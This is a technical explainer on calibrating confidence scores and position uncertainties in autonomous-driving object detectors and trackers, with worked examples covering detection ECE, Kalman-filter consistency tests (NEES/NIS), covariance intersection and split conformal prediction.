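Many detectors propose several boxes for each object and then remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression. This procedure keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The surviving boxes keep their scores, but suppression changes the fraction of boxes that are correct. Suppose a network places three boxes with a score of 0.9 on each of 100 pedestrians. Each pedestrian can match only one box, so 100 of the 300 boxes are correct. After suppression, all 100 remaining boxes are correct, so the score of 0.9, which was much too high before, is now slightly too low.

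Post-processing can also make a detector overconfident. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's probabilities for classes such as giraffe and elephant were underconfident before post-processing and overconfident after it. Suppression may cause this because it keeps the highest of several noisy scores, which leaves a false detection with its most exaggerated score. Engineers should therefore fit a recalibration map to the boxes that remain after all post-processing, and refit it whenever they change the suppression settings.

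Detection transformers, a newer family of detectors, output a fixed number of candidate boxes, only some of which are reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) proposes measuring calibration for each real object instead of each box. The measured calibration then depends on both the network and the rule used to select its boxes.

### Objects without a score

Küppers and colleagues measure a detector's calibration against precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, instead of accuracy. They rule out calibrating to recall, the share of real objects found, because a missed object has no score to adjust. If a detector reports 500 boxes with a score of 0.9 and 450 of them contain pedestrians, it is perfectly calibrated whether there were 450 pedestrians or 1,000.

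Even very good detectors often miss objects. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) tested Co-DETR, one of the most accurate public detectors at the time. About 90% of the boxes it reported on COCO were correct, but it found only 77% of the objects.

One solution is to assign probabilities to places as well as to boxes. *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View* (Kängsepp and Kull, 2022) proposes calibrated uncertainties for driving with poor visibility or hidden areas, both for lists of objects and for grids that divide a top-down view of the surroundings into cells. A cell can have a probability even if no box covers it. For example, a parked van might hide a piece of road where the grid gives a 2% chance of a pedestrian. Under the cost rule with a threshold of 1%, the car should slow down even though the detector's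 list is empty. Evaluators can test such probabilities by counting how many of the areas rated at 2% contained someone, but they need to know whether anyone was behind the van, which the camera image does not show.

Calibrated cells do not guarantee a calibrated probability for a whole region. If 50 cells each have a 2% chance of being occupied, the chance that at least one is occupied is 64% if the cells are independent, but 2% if they are always all occupied or all empty. Evaluators therefore have to test calibration separately for regions. This work is at an early stage, and *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, a later benchmark covering three datasets, still describes predicting errors in such maps as underexplored.

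### Detection ECE and localisation-aware ECE

For Küppers and colleagues, a detector is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p, class = y, box = r) = p, for every p, y and r,

where r is the position and size of the box. Detection ECE estimates the average deviation from this condition:

Detection ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |prec_b − conf_b|,

where prec_b is the precision in bin b. Evaluators can divide the boxes into bins by confidence alone, as later papers often do, or by position and size as well.

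The additional bins reveal errors that cancel in the overall average. R-FCN's calibration error on COCO increased towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement may first appear. Another detector, SSD, had a calibration error of 11.4% when the bins separated boxes by width and height. Recalibrating its scores without using width and height reduced this to 10.7%, while using them as well reduced it to 4.7%. Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance, because Küppers and colleagues included bins with as few as eight boxes.

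Detection ECE does not measure how well a correct box fits its object. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore compare confidence with precision multiplied by IoU_b, the average IoU of the correct boxes in the bin. For each class, they calculate

Localisation-aware ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |conf_b − prec_b × IoU_b|

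and then average the results over the classes.

The same confidence can be too low by one measure and too high by the other. Suppose the boxes in a bin have an average confidence of 0.8, 90% of them are correct, and the correct ones have an average IoU of 0.8. Under detection ECE, the confidence is 10 percentage points too low. Under localisation-aware ECE, the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the confidence is 8 points too high.

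Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, derive detection ECE and localisation-aware ECE from one definition of calibration. Let Z be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how correct a detection is. A detector is calibrated if, for every confidence p, the boxes with confidence p have an average Z of p. Setting Z to 1 above an IoU threshold and 0 below it gives detection ECE, and setting Z to the IoU itself gives localisation-aware ECE.

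The choice affects Bayesian fusion and the cost rule, which both use the score and need the probability that a pedestrian is there. With localisation-aware calibration, a score of 0.72 could mean that a pedestrian is certainly there but the box fits badly, or that there is a 72% chance of a pedestrian and the box would fit perfectly. For these uses, an engineer should calibrate the probability that the object exists and report its position uncertainty separately.

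### Which detections to count

Detectors often keep up to 100 boxes per image, but COCO's validation images contain only 7.3 objects on average. Oksuz and colleagues showed that the extra boxes can distort localisation-aware ECE, a calibration measure. They filled the unused places with one-pixel dummy boxes that had a confidence of 0. These boxes are never correct, so they are perfectly calibrated, and adding them lowered the ECE without changing average precision. For example, if ten boxes have an average calibration gap of 0.2, adding 90 dummies reduces the average to 0.02.

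Kuzucu and colleagues found a related fault in most earlier comparisons of calibration methods. Researchers had calculated detection ECE on the boxes scoring above 0.3 but average precision on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. The two results therefore described different sets of detections, but a car would use only one. The choice of threshold also affected which method ranked best. Cal-DETR, which calibrates a detector during training, had the lowest detection ECE at 0.3, but temperature scaling had a lower one at all other thresholds.

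The earlier comparisons had also put recalibration at a disadvantage by fitting the maps to a different dataset. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the test on COCO with maps fitted to held-out COCO images, using the detector Deformable DETR:

| Method | Detection ECE | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7% | 44.4% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another dataset | 14.2% | 44.1% |
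| Isotonic regression, fitted on COCO | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on COCO | 0.9% | 44.1% |

On Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, Cal-DETR appeared better calibrated because the ordinary detector was poorly trained. With the usual settings, detection ECE was 13.8% for the ordinary detector and 8.4% for Cal-DETR. After longer training on larger images, the errors were 2.9% and 4.0%, respectively.

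Kuzucu and colleagues propose measuring accuracy and calibration on the same boxes, with a threshold chosen separately for each detector. They choose it by minimising the localisation-recall-precision error:

(false boxes + missed objects + localisation errors of correct boxes) / (false boxes + missed objects + correct boxes).

Each localisation error is between 0 and 1. With a low confidence threshold the detector keeps more false boxes, and with a high one it misses more objects, so the best threshold is usually in between. Average precision, by contrast, is highest when the detector keeps every box.

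With this procedure, isotonic regression reduced a version of localisation-aware ECE from 11–34% to 7–9% across 14 detectors. On Cityscapes images with artificial fog, the error also fell, from 18.5% to 10.0%. But on photographs from a different collection, with natural differences instead of added fog, the error rose slightly, from 16.4% to 17.2%.

Simple recalibration is therefore the better starting point if suitable labelled data exist, but engineers have to choose the calibration measure first. Platt scaling fitted for detection ECE worsened Deformable DETR's localisation-aware ECE on COCO from 13.2% to 16.3%. *Correctness Metric Matters* also argues for training-time calibration when the matching rule is wrong. If the rule labels good boxes around tiny people as errors during training, the network learns from those labels, and rescaling its scores later does not undo this.

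### Variance heads

To report position uncertainty, a detector can have a variance head, an additional set of outputs that estimate the variance σ² of the error in each box coordinate. Tracking filters can use these variances to decide how much weight to give each measurement. For a coordinate with predicted value μ and true value y, training minimises the Gaussian loss

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

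The first term penalises a small variance when the error is large, and the second penalises a large variance. Annotators do not have to label the uncertainty, because the network learns it from its own errors. For a group of similar inputs, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error. If this average is 0.25 square metres, the best σ is 0.5 metres. The average loss is then −0.19 if the network predicts a σ of 0.5 metres, 0.61 if it predicts 0.25 metres and 0.13 if it predicts 1 metre. The loss therefore penalises predicting half the true spread more than predicting double.

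Minimizing the loss does not guarantee correct variances on new images. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023) added a variance head to the EfficientDet detector and found its variances miscalibrated on two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K. Beemelmanns and colleagues found both overconfidence and underconfidence in their own variance estimates.

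Converting the network's outputs into a box can introduce another error. EfficientDet predicts the logarithm of a box's width relative to a template. If this logarithm is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average width is exp(0.3²/2) = 1.046 times the template's width, but exponentiating the mean gives 1. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues calculate the mean and variance after conversion with exact formulas, which is faster than drawing many random samples.

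One method of recalibrating a detector's predicted standard deviations multiplies them all by the same factor, and another uses isotonic regression. Dividing each error by the width or height of its object keeps large objects from dominating the fit. These methods reduced the calibration error by a factor of up to 15.

### Coverage and miscalibration area

Evaluators can test a predicted variance by counting how often the true value lies within the interval it implies. For a normal distribution, 90% of errors should be smaller in magnitude than 1.645σ, where σ is the predicted standard deviation. If the actual standard deviation is twice σ, only 59% will be. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) includes plots of this test for a detector that uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances.

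The miscalibration area combines the results for all intervals:

Miscalibration area = ∫₀¹ |coverage(p) − p| dp,

where coverage(p) is the share of true values inside the interval that should contain a share p. The area is 0 if every interval has the right coverage, and about 0.205 if the real spread is always twice the stated one.

Dangerous errors can occur even when the area is small, because rare large errors hardly affect it. If 1% of objects are far outside every stated interval and the rest match their variances perfectly, the area is at most 0.005. But an interval that should fail once in 10,000 cases will fail about once in 100.

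Miscalibration area also does not show whether a variance is informative. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried a rule that calculated the variance only from an object's class and distance. For their camera detector, this rule scored better than the uncalibrated variance head, with a miscalibration area of 2.4% compared with 4.4%.

The miscalibration area leaves out the largest position errors, because evaluators can calculate a position error only for a box that matches an object. Under the nuScenes rule, for example, a box 3 metres from the nearest pedestrian counts as a false detection, so its position error is not included.

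### Scores and positions under corruption

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested confidence scores and variances together on nuScenes, which has recordings from Boston and Singapore. One detector used six cameras and the other used LiDAR. They fitted the recalibration maps to 40% of the validation data and tested them on the other 60%. They also tested the detectors on data with artificial corruptions, such as snow, fog and missing laser beams, at three severities. They averaged the results over 12 score thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, and over ten classes so that rare classes counted as much as cars.

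One method applies density-aware calibration to individual objects instead of whole images. The network represents each candidate object as 256 numbers, and a separate model learns which representations are common among correctly detected training objects. For unfamiliar objects, the method adjusts each temperature or Platt scaling parameter by at most 20% to prevent extreme corrections to the scores.

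These are the results for the LiDAR detector:

| Output and recalibration | Normal data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection ECE** | | |
| None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| One isotonic map for all classes | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| One isotonic map per class | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Density-aware Platt scaling per class | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| **Miscalibration area for position** | | |
| None | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Temperature scaling per class | 1.5% | 5.3% |
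| Density-aware temperature scaling per class | 1.5% | 4.0% |

A separate isotonic map for each class removed most of the error in the scores on normal data, and mean average precision stayed at 54.5%. A single map did much worse, probably because the scores of different classes needed different corrections. The flexibility of isotonic regression mattered less. At one threshold, class-wise Platt scaling reached a detection ECE of 2.3% with 20 parameters, while the ten isotonic maps had 1,364 in total.

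Under corruption, the isotonic maps fitted to normal data still cut the error in the scores by about two thirds, from 22.5% to 7.1% with class-wise recalibration. But this was almost four times the error on normal data, and adjusting for unfamiliar objects lowered it only slightly. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the recalibrated models as close to the uncalibrated one under corruption. This is true of the position errors, which were 5.3% with recalibration and 6.4% without, but not of the class-wise recalibrated scores.

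The increase in the position error from 1.5% on normal data to 5.3% on corrupted data could make a safety margin fail much more often. If the error came entirely from standard deviations that were all too small by the same factor, the real spread would be 5% larger than stated on normal data and 18% larger on corrupted data. With an 18% larger spread, a safety margin that should fail once in a million cases would fail about 29 times in a million.

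The benefit of the density-aware method also depended on the corruption. In snow, it reduced the LiDAR detector's position miscalibration from 4.5% to 2.2%. But when the corruption shifted the data out of alignment, it increased miscalibration from 7.6% to 8.9%, above the 8.2% without recalibration. This may be because objects in misaligned data still look familiar.

Beemelmanns and colleagues also studied a real change of location by training and calibrating the camera detector in Boston and testing it in Singapore. Detection ECE was 10.1% without recalibration, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with its density-aware version. Recalibration transferred less well for the position variances, reducing their miscalibration area from 10.1% to 8.6% with temperature scaling and to 8.4% with its density-aware version.

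None of these results include pedestrians or other objects that the detector missed completely because of the snow or fog.

Ensembles, which had often improved calibration in image classification, did not help here. On normal data, an ensemble of six LiDAR detectors had a detection ECE of 16.0% and a position miscalibration area of 23.1%, both worse than the single uncalibrated detector. The difficulty is in deciding which of the six networks' boxes belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, the software that combines them merged boxes from neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. Two training-time methods designed for 2D images, including Cal-DETR, also did not meaningfully improve the LiDAR detector's confidence scores.

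## Measurement covariance and Kalman-filter fusion

A detector estimates where a pedestrian is in one frame, but a car also needs estimates of how fast the pedestrian is walking and where they will be a second later. Tracking filters compute these by combining measurements from many frames and sensors. The Kalman filter, one of the most widely used, weights each measurement according to its covariance, a matrix describing the expected size of the measurement's errors and how they vary together. The filter therefore gives too much weight to a detector that understates its position errors, just as fusing class probabilities gives too much weight to an overconfident detector.

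### Predict, weigh, update

A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of an object's state, such as its position and velocity, and a covariance P for the errors of that estimate. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, describe the cycle that the filter repeats for each measurement:

1. **Predict.** The filter moves the estimate forward in time with a motion model, for example constant velocity. It also increases P by the process noise Q, a covariance for everything the motion model leaves out, such as sudden braking.
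2. **Weigh.** The filter calculates the Kalman gain, K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹. H is a matrix that picks out the measured parts of the state, and R is the measurement covariance.
3. **Update.** The filter subtracts the predicted measurement from the real one. This difference is the innovation. The estimate moves by K times the innovation, and P shrinks to (I − KH)P, where I is the identity matrix.

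For a single quantity, the gain is P/(P + R). The gain is close to 1 if the measurement is much more precise than the prediction, and close to 0 if the measurement is much less precise.

Suppose the filter predicts that a pedestrian is 10 metres away, with a variance of 1 square metre, and the detector reports 13 metres. The detector's errors have a variance of 4, but its reported variance is 0.25. The gain is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the estimate moves to 12.4 metres, and the filter's computed variance falls to 0.2.

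The real error variance for any gain is

(1 − K)² P + K² R_real,

which is 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6 here. The prediction alone had an error variance of 1, so the filter would have done better to ignore the detector. With the correct R of 4, the gain is 0.2, the estimate is 10.6 metres, and the reported and real variances are both 0.8.

| Stated measurement variance | Gain | Reported variance | Real error variance |
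|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 4 (correct) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

Overstating the variance by a factor of four wastes some information, but the reported variance stays above the real one. Understating it as 1.5 is enough to make the real error as large as it would be without the detector.

The filter does not correct this mistake by itself. The reported variance depends on P and R but not on the measured value, so a reading of 30 metres would also give a variance of 0.2.

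### Rejecting good measurements

Before an update, trackers usually check whether a measurement could plausibly belong to the object. This check, called gating, compares the innovation with its stated covariance, S = H P Hᵀ + R. For a scalar measurement, the tracker divides the squared innovation by S and rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a limit.

The limit comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared independent normal variables, each with a variance of 1. Its mean equals the number of variables, called its degrees of freedom. For a measurement with two coordinates, Gammelli and colleagues give a limit of 9.21, which accepts 99% of good measurements if the covariances are right.

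An understated R makes S too small, so the gate becomes too narrow. If both coordinates have the variances from the example, S is 1.25 in each, but the actual innovation variance is 1 + 4 = 5. The gate then rejects 32% of good measurements instead of 1%. Trackers delete a track after several frames without an accepted measurement, so an overconfident detector can cause the car to lose track of a pedestrian even when the detector finds that pedestrian in every frame.

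### How trackers choose R

*Deep LG-Track* (2025) notes that most trackers use one fixed measurement covariance, R, for all detections, and *UTrack* (2024) notes that developers usually set it by hand. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) instead calculated R from the training data, by matching detections to real objects and taking the variance of the differences. It matched only pairs less than 2 metres apart, so the variance left out the largest errors.

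A fixed R also averages over easy and hard cases. If the error variance is 0.1 for nearby pedestrians and 1.9 for equally many distant ones, a fixed value of 1.0 understates the variance for the distant ones by almost half. A variance head can supply a separate R for each object. *UTrack* estimates R for each object from the spread of the overlapping boxes that a detector proposes for it.

Other trackers, including *Deep LG-Track*, adjust R according to the detection's confidence score, so the filter depends directly on how well that score is calibrated. If a tracker multiplies R by 1 − c, where c is the score, raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the resulting covariance to a tenth of its previous value. Even a perfectly calibrated score would be a doubtful basis for this rule, because the probability that an object is a pedestrian does not determine how accurately the box fits.

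### NEES and NIS

A filter is consistent if its errors average zero and their real covariance equals the reported P. Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*, describe the two standard tests. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) is

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e,

where e is the difference between the estimated and true states. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is

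NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν,

where ν is the innovation. If the filter's assumptions hold, both follow chi-square distributions. NEES averages the number of state components and NIS the number of measured quantities. Higher averages indicate overconfidence and lower ones underconfidence. In the example with one quantity, both should average 1, but NEES averages 2.6/0.2 = 13 and NIS averages 5/1.25 = 4.

Engineers can calculate NEES only in simulation or on labelled recordings because it requires the true state. NIS does not, so a runtime monitor can calculate it on the road. Griebel and colleagues propose this kind of self-assessment for automated driving but point out that it is unreliable with few measurements. For ten measurements with two coordinates each, the average NIS should be 2, but chance alone takes it above 3.14 in 5% of cases. With 100 measurements, this 5% threshold falls to 2.34. In a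 track with only ten measurements, a monitor would usually miss innovation variances 25% larger than stated, because they would raise the average only to about 2.5. Griebel and colleagues therefore developed a method that reports how certain its own assessment is.

Gating can also make overconfidence harder to detect. In the two-coordinate example, the average NIS is 8 over all measurements but only 3.7 over those that pass the gate, so the monitor should include the rejected measurements too.

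A more serious weakness is that NIS compares measurements with predictions made from earlier measurements, so an error shared by all of them cancels out. Suppose a detector places a stationary pedestrian 1 metre too far away in every frame, with an additional random error of 0.5 metres, and states a standard deviation of 1 metre. After 25 frames, a filter that assumes the pedestrian is standing still reports a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, but its estimate is still about 1 metre off. NEES is about 25 instead of 1, while NIS is about 0.25, which suggests the filter is too cautious.

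*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) simulated a mobile phone network tracking a drone by its radio echoes. The normalized innovation squared (NIS) averaged 0.55, well below the ideal value of 3, which means the measurements fell closer to the Kalman filter's predictions than its covariance implied. But the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) averaged 23.3 instead of 4, so the errors in the estimated state were larger than the filter's covariance implied. The detector used conventional radar processing rather than a neural network, but the Kalman equations are the same whatever produces the measurements.

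Rescaling R could not correct both values, because both fall as R increases. The values were wrong partly because the measured range was consistently about 8 metres too short, with a random spread of only 2.3 metres, and partly because the filter assumed a fixed height and constant velocity, which did not match the drone's real motion and geometry closely enough. Gurung and colleagues conclude that later components should not use such a filter's uncertainty for gating or fusion. A runtime monitor that checked only NIS would not have detected anything dangerous.

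### Tuning for tracking accuracy

Developers often choose Q and R by trying many values and keeping those with the best tracking score. In *CANMOT*, Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) tested how this affects consistency. They tracked seven classes of road users in nuScenes, using boxes from the LiDAR detector CenterPoint. Their tracking score was average multi-object tracking accuracy, which penalises missed objects, false tracks and identity switches, where the tracker confuses one object with another.

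They measured R by matching the detector's boxes to the labelled objects and calculating the covariance of the errors, separately for each class. They measured these errors along and across each object instead of along the map's axes, because errors in the two directions differ. They measured Q from the errors of constant-velocity predictions. They then compared these measured values with values that an automatic search had tuned for the tracking score:

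| Choice of Q and R | Tracking score | Identity switches | Average NEES (ideal: 9) | Cases above the 95% limit (ideal: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned, shared by all classes | 73.3 | 226 | 1,902.5 | 96.1% |
| Both tuned for each class | 73.8 | 208 | 2,092.3 | 93.8% |
| R measured, Q tuned for each class | 73.5 | 190 | 20.4 | 24.6% |
| Both measured for each class | 71.9 | 240 | 49.4 | Not reported |

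Tuning both covariances for each class gave the best tracking score, but the filter's errors were far larger than its estimated uncertainty implied. Its average NEES was 2,092, which would mean the standard deviations were about 15 times too small if all were off by the same factor. Keeping the measured R reduced this factor to 1.5 and produced the fewest identity switches, but lowered the tracking score by 0.3 points. For pedestrians, the score was 83.4 with the measured R and 83.3 with the tuned one, while the average NEES was 18.4 and 1,965.5, respectively.

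The tracking score allows such extreme overconfidence because it hardly depends on the overall scale of the covariances. In the equations, dividing P, Q and R by 100 leaves the gain and every position estimate unchanged but makes NEES 100 times as large. This tracker also matched boxes to tracks by their overlap, not their covariance, so the search could settle on any scale, whereas a measured R fixes it.

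Even the best version was not consistent. In the example of the two trucks, an error factor of 1.5 turned a risk of one in a million into about 760 in a million. No version passed a statistical test for consistency, although Osterburg and colleagues call it exploratory because their cases were not independent. They also tuned and tested the filters on the same recordings, so results on new roads would probably be worse. They suggest including calibration in the tuning objective in future.

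### Errors that persist between frames

Measuring both covariances did not make the filter consistent either. Osterburg and colleagues measured Q and R on the test recordings themselves, and NEES was still 43, so a difference between datasets cannot be the whole explanation. A likely cause is that the Kalman filter assumes errors in successive frames are independent, but a detector that misjudges the length of a half-hidden truck will probably make a similar mistake in the next frame, when the truck looks almost the same.

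The effect is easy to calculate for a stationary object. If each measurement has variance R and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n measurements has variance

R (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With R = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a filter that assumes independence computes a variance of 0.1 after ten frames, but the actual variance is 0.55. After 100 frames, the filter computes 0.01, while the actual variance is still 0.505. As with fused class probabilities, engineers therefore have to test the combined output as well as the detector's output.

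Missed detections also persist across frames. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that the standard tracking model assumes detections are independent from frame to frame, although those close together in time are highly correlated. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in each frame, independence would make the chance of five misses in a row 1 in 100,000. A tracker that uses this figure will treat the pedestrian as gone, when glare from a low sun may have obscured the camera's view for half a second.

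Engineers often compensate by inflating R above its measured value. In the example, multiplying R by 5.5 gives the correct variance after ten frames, but after 100 frames the filter's variance would be 0.055, about a ninth of the real variance. Inflation delays the overconfidence caused by a lasting error but does not remove it. A larger Q can limit this overconfidence by giving older measurements less weight. This may be why the tuned Q in *CANMOT* brought NEES closer to 9 than the measured Q did.

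R can also change during driving. Gammelli and colleagues describe a storm in which a camera's measurements repeatedly fail the NIS gate while the radar works normally. The filter inflates the camera's R, relies more on the radar, and restores the camera's weight after the rain. This adjustment works for errors that show up in the innovations, but it would not have helped with the drone, where NIS was already too low.

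For a steady error, the textbook recommends adding the sensor's bias to the state, so that the filter estimates it along with the position. But if a single sensor reads 11 metres, the filter cannot tell whether the pedestrian is at 11 metres, or at 10 metres and the sensor has a bias of 1 metre. It needs a second sensor with different errors, or some other information about the true distance.

### Fusing estimates with unknown correlation

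Errors can also be correlated between sensors or between separate filters. Two trackers might use the same map, or one might already include the other's measurements. If their errors are independent, the filter can add the inverses of their covariances. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Fusing them as if they were independent gives a variance of 0.5, but if the second estimate is a copy of the first, the real variance is still 1.

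Covariance intersection, a method from 1997, avoids the assumption of independence. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹,

where ω is between 0 and 1. The fused estimate is P(ω P₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates. Engineers usually choose the ω that makes P smallest. In the example, P is 1 for every ω, so the method reports no gain in precision. This is correct if one estimate copies the other and too cautious otherwise.

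Covariance intersection is more useful when sensors have different strengths. Suppose a camera has a variance of 0.04 sideways and 4 in distance, and a radar has the reverse. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 0.08 in both directions, compared with 0.04 for independent fusion. The fused estimate is accurate in both directions, while each sensor alone is accurate in only one, and the reported variance is safe whatever the correlation between the sensors.

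Covariance intersection protects against double counting but not against overconfident components. Its guarantee holds only if each input covariance is at least as large as the real one, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states explicitly. If two detectors each report a variance of 0.25 when the real variance is 4, covariance intersection gives a fused variance of 0.25. With equal weights, the real variance of the fused estimate is 2 if the detectors' errors are independent and 4 if they are identical.

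Covariance intersection also discards information. *State Estimation* (2026) criticises it for treating all data as fully correlated and being unable to use the independent part. Split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), divides each covariance into a part that may be correlated and a part known to be independent. If two estimates each have variance 1, split equally between the two parts, the fused variance is 0.75, compared with 1 under ordinary covariance intersection. To use this method, an engineer needs evidence that the second part is independent.

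### Learned covariances

A neural network can also predict covariances that change with the situation. *CoCo-InEKF* (Baumgartner, Müller and colleagues, 2026) does this for a two-legged robot that estimates its own motion from its joints and inertial sensors. Such robots usually treat each foot either as fixed to the ground or as providing no information, which fails when a foot slips. The network instead predicts a covariance for the velocity of each contact point. This covariance can be large in the direction of a slip and small in another direction.

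Baumgartner and colleagues trained the network by running the whole filter in simulation and penalising errors in the estimated velocity. With this network, NEES was within its 95% limits in 52.1% of time steps on simulated dances. The figure was 37.7% for a filter given the true yes-or-no contacts, and about 18% for filters given contacts predicted by a network. The typical velocity error was also less than half that of the filters given predicted contacts.

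Consistency improved even though the training rewarded only accuracy, whereas tuning for accuracy in *CANMOT* ruined it. This may be because this network changed only the contact covariances, so the noise values for the other sensors still set the scale. However, the filters with predicted yes-or-no contacts were mostly underconfident, so the comparison is weak evidence that learned covariances prevent overconfidence.

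In *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026) trained a car's tracking filter directly for consistency. In KalmanNet, an earlier filter, a network predicts the gain, so the filter does not need Q or R, but it also outputs no covariance. The new version adds a learned covariance and trains it with the loss eᵀP⁻¹e + ln det P, where det P is the determinant of P. The loss extends the Gaussian loss for variance heads to several quantities, and its first term is NEES.

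The table shows how often the NEES for position was within its 90% limits on two driving datasets, so the ideal value is 90%.

| Filter | nuScenes | View-of-Delft |
|---|---|---|
| KalmanNet with additions, including the learned covariance | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Base KalmanNet | 55.8% | 77.0% |
| Classical filter with several motion models | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Classical filter that adjusts Q and R while running | 33.5% | 33.3% |

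Both learned filters were more consistent than the classical ones, but Mehrfard and colleagues had not tuned the classical filters intensively for this data. The additions helped only slightly on nuScenes and reduced consistency on View-of-Delft.

The warning from the drone study also applies to the classical filter that adjusts its own covariances. On View-of-Delft, its position NIS was within the limits in 79.4% of cases, the best result of the four, but its NEES was within them in only 33.3%, the worst. The filter derives its covariances from the innovations (the differences between measurements and predictions), which may explain why the covariances matched the innovations much better than the real errors.

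The learned covariance was also miscalibrated in both directions. On nuScenes, the median NEES for position was 0.44, well below the 1.39 expected for two coordinates, so the filter overestimated its uncertainty for most objects. But the mean was 4.5, above the expected 2, even after Mehrfard and colleagues excluded the highest 5% of values, because position errors for a minority of objects were much larger than the filter's uncertainty estimates implied.

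## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Recalibrated scores and learned covariances are estimates, and test data can show only roughly how wrong they are. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, replaces a component's single answer with a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen average rate, such as 90%. The method makes no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The confidence scores do not have to be calibrated. An assessor can therefore accept the guarantee without understanding the network, which makes the method attractive for certification.

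### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and n labelled calibration cases that the network did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is large when the answer y fits the input x badly. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the softmax value of class y.
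2. Calculate this score for the true answer in each calibration case.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. This score is the calibration quantile, q.
4. For a new input, output the set of all answers whose nonconformity score is at most q.

With n = 99 and α = 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every class with a softmax value of at least 0.15. If the network gives 0.80 to clear road, 0.19 to a plastic bag and 0.01 to a pedestrian, the set is {clear road, plastic bag}.

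The coverage theorem states that the set contains the true answer Y with probability

1 − α ≤ P(Y is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The theorem assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. Independent cases from the same distribution meet this condition. The upper bound also requires that the scores have no ties.

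The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) show in the background to *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. The 99 calibration scores and the new case's score, calculated for its true answer, are equally likely to fall in any order, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it does not exceed q and the true answer is in the set.

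This argument does not depend on how good the network is. But if α is too small for the amount of data, the set has to contain every possible answer. For example, with 99 cases and α = 0.5%, the position is 100, but there are only 99 calibration scores.

The same steps work for measured quantities. If a network predicts a distance and a standard deviation σ, the nonconformity score can be the absolute error divided by σ. If the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviations were correct, q would be about 1.645. If q is 2.4 instead, the 90% interval becomes the predicted distance plus or minus 2.4σ, which corrects for the network's understated standard deviations.

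### Coverage from one calibration set

The guaranteed 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. A car maker calibrates a component once and then sells it in thousands of cars, so the coverage from that one calibration set matters more. If the scores have no ties, this coverage follows the distribution

Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

In the example, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and 6% give less than 85%. With 1,000 calibration cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

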